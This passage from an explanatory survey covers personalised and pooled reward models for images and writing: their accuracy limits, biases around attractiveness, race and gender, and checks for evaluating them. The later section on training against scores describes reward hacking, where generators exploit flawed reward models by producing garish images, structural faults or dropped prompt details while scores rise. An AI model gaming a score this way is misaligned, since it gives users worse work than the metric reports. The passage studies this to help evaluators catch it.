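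None of the models reached 62.4%, the lowest possible value of the consensus ceiling. A better model of what designers generally prefer could therefore outperform these personal models without any data about the individual. DesignPref shows that people differ and that personal data can help, but it does not show that consensus models have reached their highest possible accuracy.

### The ceiling for a model of one person

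A personal model can give different designers different answers, so each designer's consistency limits its accuracy, but disagreements between designers don't. If a designer would choose A with probability *q* each time she saw a pair, even a perfect model of her could be right at most max(q, 1 − q) of the time. She would repeat her choice with probability q² + (1 − q)². These are the same formulas as before, applied to one person's repeated choices instead of different people's choices.

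If designers repeat every choice, a personal model could reach 100% accuracy. If they repeat 80% of their choices, the highest accuracy it could reach is between 80% and 89%. If they repeat only 62.4%, they agree with one another as often as with themselves. Their disagreement would then come entirely from inconsistency, and a personal model could do no better than a consensus one. DesignPref's designers judged each pair once, so we can't tell from the dataset which case is closest to the truth, or whether 60.16% is far from the best possible result.

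Measuring each designer's consistency would have taken only nine minutes, enough to repeat 60 pairs at nine seconds each. If one designer repeats 80% of 60 choices, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, and the average across all 20 designers would be much more precise. The evaluator should swap the left and right positions and wait about a week, since people who remember their first answers will look more consistent than they are. A much longer wait would also pick up real changes in people's standards, as may have happened with the annotator who returned after six months.

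### Three ways to build a personal reward model

Personal reward models differ mainly in what they record about a person. A model can store written criteria, a list of numbers that places the person among other people, or weights on visual qualities.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (Lee, Heo and Lee, 2025) presents PIGReward, which uses written criteria to judge images. It starts with a few pairs of images and the person's choice from each. A vision-language model writes an explanation of each choice, for example that the person seems to like muted colours and open landscapes. A second model uses these explanations to write criteria for a new pair, scores both images on each criterion and picks the one with the higher total. The system needs no further training for a new person, and in tests its accuracy rose steadily as the number of past choices increased from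 one to eight.

PIGReward predicted 63.76% of choices on Pick-a-Pic, a large public collection in which people wrote prompts and chose between the resulting images. The vision-language model it builds on predicted 61.52% with the same history but without the extra training. On the researchers' own benchmark, for which 75 people ranked images, PIGReward scored 84.91% and the best alternative scored 67.92%. This test appears, from the reported percentages, to have had only about 106 pairs, which would make the margin of error around ±7 points. PIGReward's lead over general models on Pick-a-Pic is less convincing, because PickScore, a general model trained on Pick-a-Pic data, scored only 51%, barely better than guessing. The test may not have suited the general models.

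A client can read and correct the written criteria, which is useful because an inferred reason can be wrong even when it predicts the client's choices well. If the system inferred that the secretary likes snowy mountains from the snow in two of her favourite pictures, she could tell it that she had liked the light.

PAMELA, introduced in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026), predicts each person's image ratings with a model trained on many people's ratings. About 200 people gave roughly 70,000 ratings to 5,077 images from the generators Flux 2 and Nano Banana, with 15 people rating each image. The model uses the image, its prompt, a description of its style and content, the person's demographic details, and a list of numbers representing that person. Training adjusts this list so that the predictions match the person's ratings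 as closely as possible.

A new user has no such list, so she first rates 15 images. PAMELA averages the embeddings of those images, giving more weight to the ones she rated higher. It then finds the five people in the training data whose averages are most similar to hers and blends their lists, giving the closest matches the most weight. If the secretary's favourites resemble those of five people who like soft light and open spaces, PAMELA predicts that she will share their tastes.

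For 27 new users, PAMELA correctly predicted which of two images a person had rated higher 66.31% of the time, compared with 64.27% for HPSv3, a reward model of average preference. The 66.31% is the best result from 11 reported settings for the number of rated images and similar users. The lowest was 63.7%, so accuracy might be slightly lower for another group of users. PAMELA had also been trained on ratings of the same kind of image, while the researchers used HPSv3 without further training, so some of the two-point gain may not come from personalisation.

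Pairs on which two people had opposite preferences give a cleaner test, because a model that gives both people the same answer is right exactly half the time. PAMELA was right 61.44% of the time for people in its training data and 55.23% for new users. It therefore learns individual taste, but much less of it from a new user's 15 ratings than from the hundreds given by people in its training data.

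Many of the remaining errors involve pairs that a person rated almost equally. When Maerten and colleagues excluded these pairs, PAMELA's accuracy rose to nearly 80%. Small differences on a slider may well be noise, so the accuracy on clear preferences is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the model.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, describe a method called PAT, which stores a person's taste as 50 weights. A vision-language model first labelled 50,000 images with about 512 attributes, such as art style, colours and mood. A neural network then compressed these into 50 qualities, and an evaluator model learned to score any image on each one. Only the weights differ from person to person:

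personal score = w₁ × quality₁ + w₂ × quality₂ + … + w₅₀ × quality₅₀

PAT fits the weights to the person's past choices with the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose there were only two qualities, warmth and detail. Poster A scores 2 for warmth and 1 for detail, and poster B scores 1 and 3. The secretary's weights are 1.5 for warmth and 0.25 for detail, so her totals are 3.25 for A and 2.25 for B. With that difference of 1, the predicted probability that she chooses A is about 73%. Ben from the committee has weights of 0.5 and 1, so his totals are 2 for A and 3.5 for B, and the predicted probability that he chooses A is about 18%.

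Fitting 50 weights to a dozen choices would mostly fit noise. PAT therefore models each person's weights as a shared set plus a personal adjustment, and penalises large adjustments. Predictions for a new user start close to the average and move away from it only as her choices provide evidence that her tastes differ.

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 people who made the most choices in Pick-a-Pic, holding back 50 pairs from each. It correctly predicted 77.14% of those choices, compared with 69.53% when everyone had the same weights. Both versions score images on the same qualities, so this is a fairer test of personalisation than PAMELA's comparison with HPSv3. PAT may have done better because Pick-a-Pic users chose between images for their own prompts and so knew what they wanted. They also often compared several images for one prompt, and the researchers don't mention keeping those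 images together when they divided the data, so the same or very similar images may have appeared in both training and test pairs. If so, PAT could partly have learned which particular pictures a person liked.

In a test with invented users, the fitted weights predicted about 90% of new choices but did not always match the users' true weights. For one user, true weights of 0.11 and 0.22 came out as 0.00 and 0.44. When qualities tend to occur together, different sets of weights can give nearly the same predictions, so an evaluator shouldn't tell a client that she doesn't care about a quality just because its fitted weight is zero.

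### When personalisation is worth the effort

| Comparison | Without the person's own data | With it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on DesignPref, average or own examples | 57.62% | 58.89% | 1.3 |
| UIClip on DesignPref, trained on everyone or one designer | 57.45% | 60.16% | 2.7 |
| HPSv3 and PAMELA, new users | 64.27% | 66.31% | 2.0 |
| PAT, shared or personal weights | 69.53% | 77.14% | 7.6 |

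The accuracies come from different people and tasks, so only the gains within each row are comparable. A gain of two points means two more correct predictions per hundred pairs. That may be worthwhile for a service that ranks millions of images, but someone commissioning a single logo would hardly notice it.

Images made with a personal score showed a similarly modest benefit. Maerten and colleagues used the predictor to improve prompts for six people in PAMELA's training data, and participants then compared the resulting images. Images tailored to the viewer scored 1065 on an Elo scale (a rescaled version of Bradley–Terry scores), those tailored to someone else scored 1038, and those from the original prompts scored 1016. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer an image tailored to them over one tailored to someone else about 54% of the time, and over the original about 57% of the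 time. Much of the benefit therefore came from features that people liked in general. Bai and colleagues report that PAT's images beat the unmodified generator's 63% of the time, but the judge was GPT-5.5, working from a profile of each person's past choices, and the people themselves never saw the images.

The gains also have to justify the time people spend giving examples. In DesignPref, labelling 360 training pairs took a designer nearly an hour. PAMELA uses only 15 ratings, but with five it did worse than HPSv3, at about 64%. Using 20 or 25 didn't help. In a separate test that averaged results over AI images, artworks and photographs, removing the list of numbers for each person lowered accuracy for known users from 73.1% to 71.2% but raised it for new users from 70.6% to 71.9%, so estimating a new user's taste from a few ratings can evidently make predictions worse. Leaving out demographic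 details lowered accuracy for new users by only 0.3 points, so a service that doesn't collect them loses little.

A general model that adapts slowly, as PAT does, is a sensible default for new users. Checking whether personalisation works for each client separately isn't practical, because telling 60% accuracy from 57% would take about 2,100 of one client's choices, by the formula for comparing generators. The provider can instead test the method on many users at once and report results for newcomers separately, because an average that includes long-standing users would hide a loss for new ones.

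Even an accurate model of someone's taste may not predict what she wants from a particular commission. Suppose the secretary loves stark black-and-white photographs of empty peaks and has chosen them for years. A personal reward model would rank such an image highest for the beginners' walk poster, but she would reject it because it would frighten off the people she wants to reach. PAMELA's raters judged how beautiful they found an image and how much they were drawn to it, with no purpose in mind. Pick-a-Pic's choices are closer to intent because people wrote the prompts themselves, but one set of weights still averages over everything a person has asked for.

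To test for this problem, the evaluator can show the secretary pairs of posters and ask both "Which do you like more?" and "Which is closer to what you meant for this walk?" If the model usually predicts the poster she likes more on the pairs where her answers differ, it should only choose between results that already satisfy the brief. PIGReward could also take the brief as input along with her past choices, so that its criteria fit the job. For a single commission, though, the secretary would probably do better to spend her few minutes answering questions about the poster than rating unrelated pictures.

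## Scoring with reward models of average preference

An image service often knows nothing about a new client's taste. If it generates eight posters for the secretary's beginners' walk but wants to show her only two, it can choose them with a pooled reward model, which scores each poster by what large numbers of other people have preferred. Scoring costs very little and takes seconds. Whether the scores help the secretary depends on how often the general preference matches what she meant.

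### How image reward models learn

The training data are pairs of images made for the same prompt, each with a record of which image someone preferred. In the usual method, described in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), training adjusts the model's scores so that the Bradley–Terry formula gives the recorded choices a high probability. It does this by reducing the loss

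loss = −ln P(the preferred image beats the rejected one)

If the model scores the preferred image 1 point higher than the other, it assigns the actual choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores that image 1 point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred image's score and lowering the other's.

A reward model of average preference scores one image at a time. Pairwise reward models always need two images, and generative reward models produce text, which generally limits them to a verdict or a score on a coarse scale.

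What a score means depends on who made the choices and what they were asked to judge. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compares the main collections of choices, and *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) quotes several of the instructions given to the people choosing.

| Reward model | Who chose | What they had to judge | Pairs |
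|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | Annotators | Match with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness | 137,000 |
| PickScore (2023) | Users of a web app, judging images for their own prompts | "Click the image you personally prefer" | 584,000 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | Annotators | Aesthetic appeal, match with the prompt and image quality | 798,000 |
| HPSv3 (2025) | Screened annotators, plus Midjourney users choosing among their own images | Aesthetics, match with the prompt and overall coherence | 1.17 million |

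Only PickScore and part of HPSv3 learn from people judging images they had requested themselves. The other annotators had to guess what someone else wanted. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv2's annotators also had to put image quality ahead of the match with the prompt. Under that rule, an annotator could correctly prefer a beautiful poster with the wrong date to a plainer one with the right date.

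Ma and colleagues took particular care to train HPSv3 on judgements that people agreed on. They had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of images, and admitted only annotators who matched the artists' verdicts on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each new pair, and the team trained only on pairs where confidence in the joint verdict exceeded 95%. HPSv3 also gives each image a range of plausible scores instead of a single number. When the ranges are wide, the predicted probability that people prefer one image to the other moves towards 50%, so a doubtful label has less influence on the training.

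The newest pooled model comes from Arena, a company that runs a public leaderboard where people enter a prompt and choose between two anonymous results. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained it on about 5 million votes covering more than 100 generators. Because the voters wrote their own prompts, their votes come closer to measuring whether an image matches what they meant. But Ban and colleagues found that the votes poorly indicate whether an image includes every requested object or respects every constraint, so they add yes-or-no checks against the prompt.

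### An average that describes nobody

Suppose half the people in the secretary's town like quiet posters and half like bold ones. Their Bradley–Terry scores for three designs are as follows.

| Poster | People who like quiet posters | People who like bold posters |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet watercolour | 3 | −2 |
| Halfway design | 2 | 2 |
| Bold graphic | −2 | 3 |

Someone who likes quiet posters picks the halfway design over the watercolour 27% of the time, and someone who likes bold ones does so 98% of the time. In the pooled data, the halfway design therefore beats the watercolour in about 63% of comparisons and, by the same arithmetic, beats the bold graphic equally often. A pooled model fits these figures perfectly by giving the halfway design a score 0.5 higher than the other two.

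The top-ranked poster is now nobody's favourite, and the prediction of 63% is wrong for every person in town. The model gives the watercolour and the bold graphic equal scores, although each half of the town prefers a different one more than 99% of the time. Collecting more choices would only reduce the statistical uncertainty in these figures.

The halfway design may be a sensible compromise if one poster has to serve the whole town, but it makes less sense when each client is ordering their own. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that the developers of the image generator Flux Krea similarly argued that averaged preferences lead to compromises that satisfy no one.

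### Judging prose without the obvious faults

A story with broken grammar or no ending will usually lose to a sound one, so a reward model for writing can predict many human choices without capturing anything about style. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which was built to remove these clues. Twenty language models responded to briefs in 51 categories, from poems to advertising copy. An automatic filter removed the roughly 15% of texts that had serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the brief. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair was kept if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths were not too far apart. This left 1,200 pairs in English and 600 in Chinese.

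Scalar reward models, which output only a number, picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. The table gives results for each of the two languages and also includes models that write out their reasoning before judging.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Four scalar reward models, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| Fourteen general language models, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
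| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters, built on DeepSeek-Qwen | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1, 14 billion parameters, built on DeepSeek-Qwen | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1, 7 billion parameters, built on Qwen2.5 | 81.8% | 73.3% |

Of the three reasoning reward models that Ying and colleagues tested, the best scored 81.8% in its better language, and their summary gives that figure for reasoning reward models in general. The other two scored between 50% and 63%, so reasoning alone cannot explain the best model's success. General language models with a reasoning mode did no better than those without one.

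The 52.7% should also be treated with caution, because one of the four scalar models, AceMath, was built for mathematics, and its English results are identical in seven of the eight genres to those of a much larger model, which looks like a copying error. Ying and colleagues stress how widely accuracy varies by genre, with one model scoring 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another 81.8%. Nearly all the scores in that genre are multiples of one eleventh, which implies about 11 pairs, so these two figures correspond to 2 and 9 correct answers. The results for English scripts are harder to dismiss, because 13 of the 14 general models chose the script that annotators had rejected in more than half of about 23 pairs.

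Newer judges have not clearly improved on this. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models including GPT-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 263 of the pairs. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, with GPT-5.2 at 53%. A written rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy by 4.6 points but helped none of the other models. The test did not include the leading models of late 2026, which may do better.

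Chen and colleagues also showed every pair in both orders. Kimi-K2.6 contradicted itself on 10.6% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and the older GPT-4o-mini on 78.7%. A judge that picks whichever text comes first is right in one order and wrong in the other, so it scores 50% on those pairs. From DeepSeek's overall accuracy of 58.4%, it follows that its accuracy on the pairs where its verdict held was

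(0.584 − 0.62 × 0.5)/0.38 ≈ 0.72

The same calculation gives Kimi only 57%. A judge can therefore give the same wrong verdict whatever the order, but with some judges an evaluator can gain a good deal by discarding every verdict that changes with the order.

### A reward model trained on stories

None of WritingPreferenceBench's scalar models specialized in fiction. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) trained specialist models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. They treated the story with more upvotes as the preferred one.

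Upvotes depend on a story's age and length as well as its quality, so the researchers corrected for both. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. The more popular story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length no longer predicted which story was more popular. These corrections mattered more than the quantity of data. Models trained on far larger datasets levelled off at 65% accuracy without the correction for time and at 70% without the correction for length.

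On 2,480 held-out pairs, the best scalar model and the best generative one both reached 78% accuracy, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model. Training the generative model to reason before judging lowered its accuracy to 72%. The near-random results on WritingPreferenceBench therefore do not reflect an inherent limit of models that output a single number. Suitable training data can make a large difference, at least for predicting the taste of the people who supplied the data.

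The learned preferences carried over only weakly to new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the scalar model was used to pick the best and worst from each set. Forty-six crowd workers then compared the two without help from the model. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. Because these pairs had the widest score gaps, agreement on two middling stories would probably be lower.

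The AI-written stories may have been so alike that readers had little preference between them. Reddit's readers may also want different things from a story. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the winners often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour. A service that used this model to choose between two drafts of a eulogy might well pick the funnier one, even if the customer wanted a solemn one.

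### What a majority label hides

These benchmarks count the majority's choice as the correct answer. Suppose 60% of readers prefer story A to story B, and three readers chosen at random decide the label. The probability that at least two of them prefer B is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 0.35. About 35% of the labels on pairs like this would therefore contradict the wider public's preference, so a model that predicted that preference perfectly would score only about 65%. When the label is A, the benchmark also penalises a model that chooses B for a client who prefers B, even though she isn't mistaken.

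Benchmark builders often remove the difficult cases. *RubricRM* (2026) describes dropping ties and pairs in which both images are bad, and also finds wrong labels in an established test set. Clear cases are useful for checking whether a reward model works at all, but they make it look more accurate than it will be on the close decisions a client faces. Dropping the pairs in which both images are bad also excludes one of the most useful verdicts a client can give, that neither result is acceptable.

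### Attractive faces

Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank portraits in groups of four. The participants believed all the portraits were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. By comparing only the photographs in each group, the researchers could largely rule out differences in realism. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when the instructions mentioned only fidelity and quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for aesthetic preference. Participants rated the faces' attractiveness after ranking them, so their rankings may have influenced those ratings.

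The researchers then used the rankings to simulate a leaderboard. Attractive AI-generated faces finished about 124 Elo points ahead of less attractive real ones, enough to win roughly 67% of comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller. The simulation used portraits selected for these differences, so the effect on a leaderboard that also includes landscapes and logos should be smaller.

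To test reward models, Mannering and colleagues edited 100 portraits, changing 40 features one at a time. Attractiveness was the feature most strongly correlated with the scores from HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and another pooled model, MPS (0.49). ImageReward's correlation with attractiveness was 0.30. It may be lower because ImageReward's annotators were given instructions that put the least weight on personal taste, though the models differ in other ways too. Making a face chubbier tended to lower its HPSv3 score, with a correlation of −0.45. That is a serious fault in a model choosing posters for the secretary, who wants walkers of all shapes to feel welcome.

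The researchers reduced the bias by estimating how much of each score came from attractiveness and subtracting it, which cut the correlation for HPSv3 on one generator's images from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction must be fitted separately for each generator, and it would be wrong for a client who had asked for a glamorous face.

### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues took sets of images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown, and scored every image in a set against the same prompt. HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even with prompts such as "dishonest". VQAScore, which measures only how well an image matches the text, ranked White people highest for favourable descriptions and much lower for unfavourable ones. Images in a set sometimes also differed in details such as earrings or background,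 but the pattern held across three collections.

Gender affected scores most in prompts about jobs. In one collection, about 27 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender differences, averaged over the reward models, were about occupations. The models tended to give higher scores to the gender that was more common in a job. But they scored men higher in a substantial number of mostly female jobs, and the researchers found no mostly male jobs in which the models scored women higher.

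The differences can have large effects when a system adjusts images to raise their scores. In one such test with HPS, 89% of the images that first showed non-White people were classified as showing White people afterwards, although the prompts did not mention race.

### When the client wants something plain or ugly

The secretary might ask for a slightly clumsy pencil drawing, so that beginners feel they don't have to be good at anything. To test whether reward models favour images that follow such requests, Guo and colleagues took 300 ordinary image descriptions and added instructions for effects that people usually rate badly, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or negative emotions. Generators made one image from each original description and one from its altered version. The reward models scored both images against the altered description. A large vision-language model labelled which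 image followed that description better, and its labels closely matched people's.

| Model | Chose the image that fitted the request |
|---|---|
| BLIP, an image–text matching model | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The reported scores imply that the unconventional image was nearly always the right answer, so a model that favored unconventional images regardless of the prompt would also have done well. This makes the BLIP and CLIP results less impressive, but HPSv3 still failed by scoring the conventional image higher most of the time when the prompt asked for the unconventional one.

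Guo and colleagues also edited happy portraits to make them sad, frightened or angry, and scored each pair with a prompt describing the negative emotion. For anger, HPSv3 scored the angry face higher in only 19% of pairs, compared with 96% for BLIP. Another test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or similar effects. Although the prompt described the effect, HPSv3 scored clean AI-generated versions 5.9 points higher on average than the photographs, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

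HPSv3 has the most carefully screened annotators of these models, and Guo and colleagues think the screening is part of the problem. Unusual tastes would show up in the pairs that people disagree about, and the 95% rule removes those pairs. PickScore did much better with less selective data, perhaps because the people choosing had written the prompts and sometimes wanted something strange. The models also differ in size and design, so these results don't prove that the screening explains the gap. Either way, high agreement among annotators doesn't make a reward model better at judging whether an output follows an individual request.

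### Where a pooled score is useful

Pooled reward models are good at catching gross failures. Ying and colleagues report that reward models reach 95% accuracy on a standard benchmark that emphasises safety violations, factual errors and failures to follow instructions. A service could reasonably use one to discard garbled posters before anyone sees them. Such models can also take little compute to train. Fein and colleagues trained their story judges in three hours to a day on one machine with eight graphics processors.

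General-purpose models can also follow average human judgement reasonably well without special training. In *How LLMs See Creativity*, Orwig and Beaty (2026) had six such models rate the creativity of 992 AI-generated images and 1,500 hand-drawn sketches. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.57 to 0.68 for the AI images and 0.29 to 0.68 for the sketches. All six rated the polished AI images higher than people did and the sketches lower, even though the instructions for the sketches were to ignore artistic quality. These models are therefore safer for ranking images of one kind than for comparing different kinds.

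Errors on single images matter less when comparing two generators. Suppose clients prefer generator A's result for 60% of briefs, and a reward model picks the same result as the client 65% of the time, whichever generator the client prefers. A then wins 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of the model's comparisons. Over 1,000 briefs, the model would put A ahead about 97% of the time, even though it would still pick the wrong result for about a third of clients.

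This works only if the errors don't favour one generator. Suppose the reward model scores the glossy finish of B's images highly, so it agrees with 80% of the clients who prefer B but only 50% of those who prefer A. Its overall agreement is 62%, almost as good as before. But A now wins only 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38% of the comparisons, even though 60% of clients prefer it, and testing more briefs makes the wrong ranking more certain.

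### Checking a reward model on a new task

Suppose the poster service wants HPSv3 to choose which two of eight drafts each client sees. It should run these checks first.

1. Define success in terms of the decision. Here it is how often the client's favourite of the eight is among the two she would see, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. If HPSv3 manages 45%, it still hides the favourite from more than half the clients. The service could then test whether HPSv3 is at least safe for discarding the two worst drafts.

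2. Collect new verdicts on real briefs, using the current generator. Forty clients judging five pairs each would give 200 verdicts. With a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts from the same client, a measured agreement of 65% would have a margin of error of about ±9 points. Clients should be able to answer "no difference" or "neither", and the service should report those cases separately. Repeating some pairs a week later shows how much agreement is possible.

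3. Look for clues that give the answer away. In a 250-pair pilot described in Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, the better item came first so often that always choosing the first scored 95.6%. A rule based on words in the file names scored 91.2%. The service should randomise the order, rename the files, and compare HPSv3 with simple rules such as "choose the more detailed picture". It should also check that the pairs aren't too easy, since all five models in the pilot scored 100% in three of its four subject areas, even with the order randomised.

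4. Show each pair in both orders if the judge compares two results at once. HPSv3 scores posters separately, so it can skip this check, but a general language model used in its place cannot.

5. Test unusual requests. About 50 briefs should ask for something plain, rough, sad or old-fashioned, with one result that follows the request and a prettier one that ignores it. If HPSv3 often prefers the prettier one, the service should first remove results that fail the brief, and turn the score off for briefs like these.

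6. Change one thing that should not matter, such as a walker's race, age, weight or attractiveness, and score the poster again. The change in score should be small compared with the usual gap between competing drafts. If it is about as large, the face could decide which poster the client sees.

7. Break the results down by generator and type of brief. An average of 65% could combine 75% for landscapes with 50% for posters of people. If the service also uses the score to compare generators, it should check that clients' verdicts put them in the same order.

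8. Repeat the checks on a smaller sample whenever the generator or the reward model changes. HPSv3 may separate good drafts from bad ones today and be of little use once every draft is competent.

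## Training a system against a score for taste

The poster service could also use HPSv3's scores to train its generator. In reinforcement learning, the generator makes several posters for a brief, HPSv3 scores them, and an update makes posters like the high-scoring ones more likely. After thousands of updates, the generator makes posters it would almost never have made before, and HPSv3 learned from few or no human choices between such posters. Suppose HPSv3 gives far too many points to an orange glow that appears on one poster in a thousand. The error hardly matters while the service only ranks drafts. But in training, each update makes the glow more common, until almost every poster has it. The scores rise while the posters get worse, which is called reward hacking.

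### Picking the best of N

A simpler way to raise a score is to generate N posters and keep the one that scores highest. Suppose a poster's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This score picks the better of two posters 75% of the time, which is good for a reward model of taste. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the winner's expected quality, with *V* for variance:

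expected quality = winning score × V(quality)/(V(quality) + V(error))

Because quality and scoring error have equal variances, error makes up half of the winning score on average, whether the system generates 10 posters or 10,000. Generating more posters always raises the winner's expected quality, but only by half as much as its expected score.

A less accurate score wastes more of the search. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) trained a story-writing model against a reward model that agreed with professional screenwriters 68% of the time. Under the same assumptions, about 71% of a winning score would be error, though some of the disagreement may come from inconsistent screenwriters. They report that the story-writing model still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality, so even a weak score can be useful.

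Now add the orange glow. One poster in 1,000 has it, and these posters are of average quality (0) but score 8.

| Posters generated | Winning score without the glow | Winner's quality without the glow | Winning score with the glow | Winner's quality with the glow | Share of score due to error with the glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 1.6 | 60% |
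| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 100% |

With the glow, quality peaks and then falls back to the average, while the winning score keeps rising. A test on ordinary pairs would probably miss this problem, because only one pair in 500 includes a poster with the glow.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes a similar simulation with N up to 65,536. When the errors followed a bell curve, quality rose steadily with N. When they came from a distribution that occasionally produces enormous values, quality never rose much above average. The size of a score's largest errors therefore matters more than its average accuracy in determining how far a developer can optimize against it.

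### How quality rises and then falls

Gao and colleagues made an influential early measurement of this effect in language models. Human verdicts would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then raised the small models' scores, both by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of up to 60,000 answers. The large model's score rose at first and then fell. For picking the best of n, it followed

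true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the errors reduce that rate as *d* grows. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the true score would peak at 1.25 when *d* is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 answers.

Errors that follow a bell curve cannot produce such a fall on their own. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the small models were trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, a reward model may keep rewarding length even after extra length stops improving the answers.

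More data postpones the peak, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) finds that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. By that rule, increasing the comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the gain by only about 41%. The paper's experiments covered 600 to 300,000 comparisons and also used a large reward model in place of people.

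Neither study measures the gap between what people choose and what they want, a limitation that Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

### What image generators exaggerate

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several scores and tracked its results on others. Training on HPSv2 produced vivid, over-saturated pictures that had higher aesthetic scores but matched their prompts less well. Training on an object detector, which checks for the requested objects, produced simple scenes centred on those objects, and aesthetic scores fell.

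Training against every score the researchers tried also produced structural faults, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a person's body with a bear's head. To see why, they collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such a fault. HPSv2 scored the picture without the fault higher in only 53% of pairs, and the object detector scored both pictures the same in 143 pairs. Training against these scores therefore does little to discourage such faults.

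The researchers then used about 200 example images to tune the instructions for a vision-language model that checks for such faults. The model scored the picture without faults higher in 80% of pairs. When they added it to HPSv2 during training, realism on a separate benchmark rose from 0.45 to 0.58, while the aesthetic score fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Training on HPSv2 alone had already raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so a generator can improve overall while also exploiting the score.

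*Follow-Your-Preference++* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the team's earlier study of inpainting, in which a generator fills in a masked part of a picture. The generator made 16 candidates for each picture. A reward model picked the best and the worst, and training taught the generator to favour the best. The team repeated this with nine reward models. GPT-4 then rated how bright, intricate and colourful the results were. The table shows its ratings for a generator called BrushNet.

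| Score used in training | Brightness | Composition | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 79.2 | 83.0 | 81.3 |
| Average rank from all nine reward models | 78.2 | 80.9 | 78.5 |
| PickScore | 73.5 | 75.0 | 70.6 |

HPSv2 pushed BrushNet towards bright, busy, vivid pictures, while PickScore pushed it towards dimmer, plainer ones. With FLUX.1 Fill, another generator, the gaps were no more than 1.2 points. BrushNet's pictures were already vivid, so HPSv2 made them garish, but it improved FLUX.1 Fill's plainer ones. A reward model that works well with one generator may therefore be a poor choice for another.

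Yuan and colleagues trace these biases to the human choices used to train the reward models. In 1,000 pairs from HPSv2's training data, GPT-4 rated the preferred pictures 1.4 points higher for brightness, 3.6 for composition and 4.1 for colour. In PickScore's data, the differences were close to zero, so the training data explains HPSv2's bias towards vivid pictures better than PickScore's bias towards muted ones.

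*Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) reports similar biases with a different training method, including exaggerated highlights with HPSv2.1 and darker tones with PickScore. It also describes a method whose pictures scored slightly lower on the reward models, but in a comparison of 360 samples, people preferred them 69% of the time for image quality and 73% for their match with the text.

The most serious problem for a client is losing things she asked for. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), long training against two reward models produced stiff, front-facing people and invented details, as the pictures drifted from their prompts towards styles that scored well. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) shows a picture, generated after 500 training updates against HPSv3, that scored highly but broke specific instructions in its prompt. On the secretary's poster, a radiant hiker could take up the space she wanted for the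 map.

### Combining several scores
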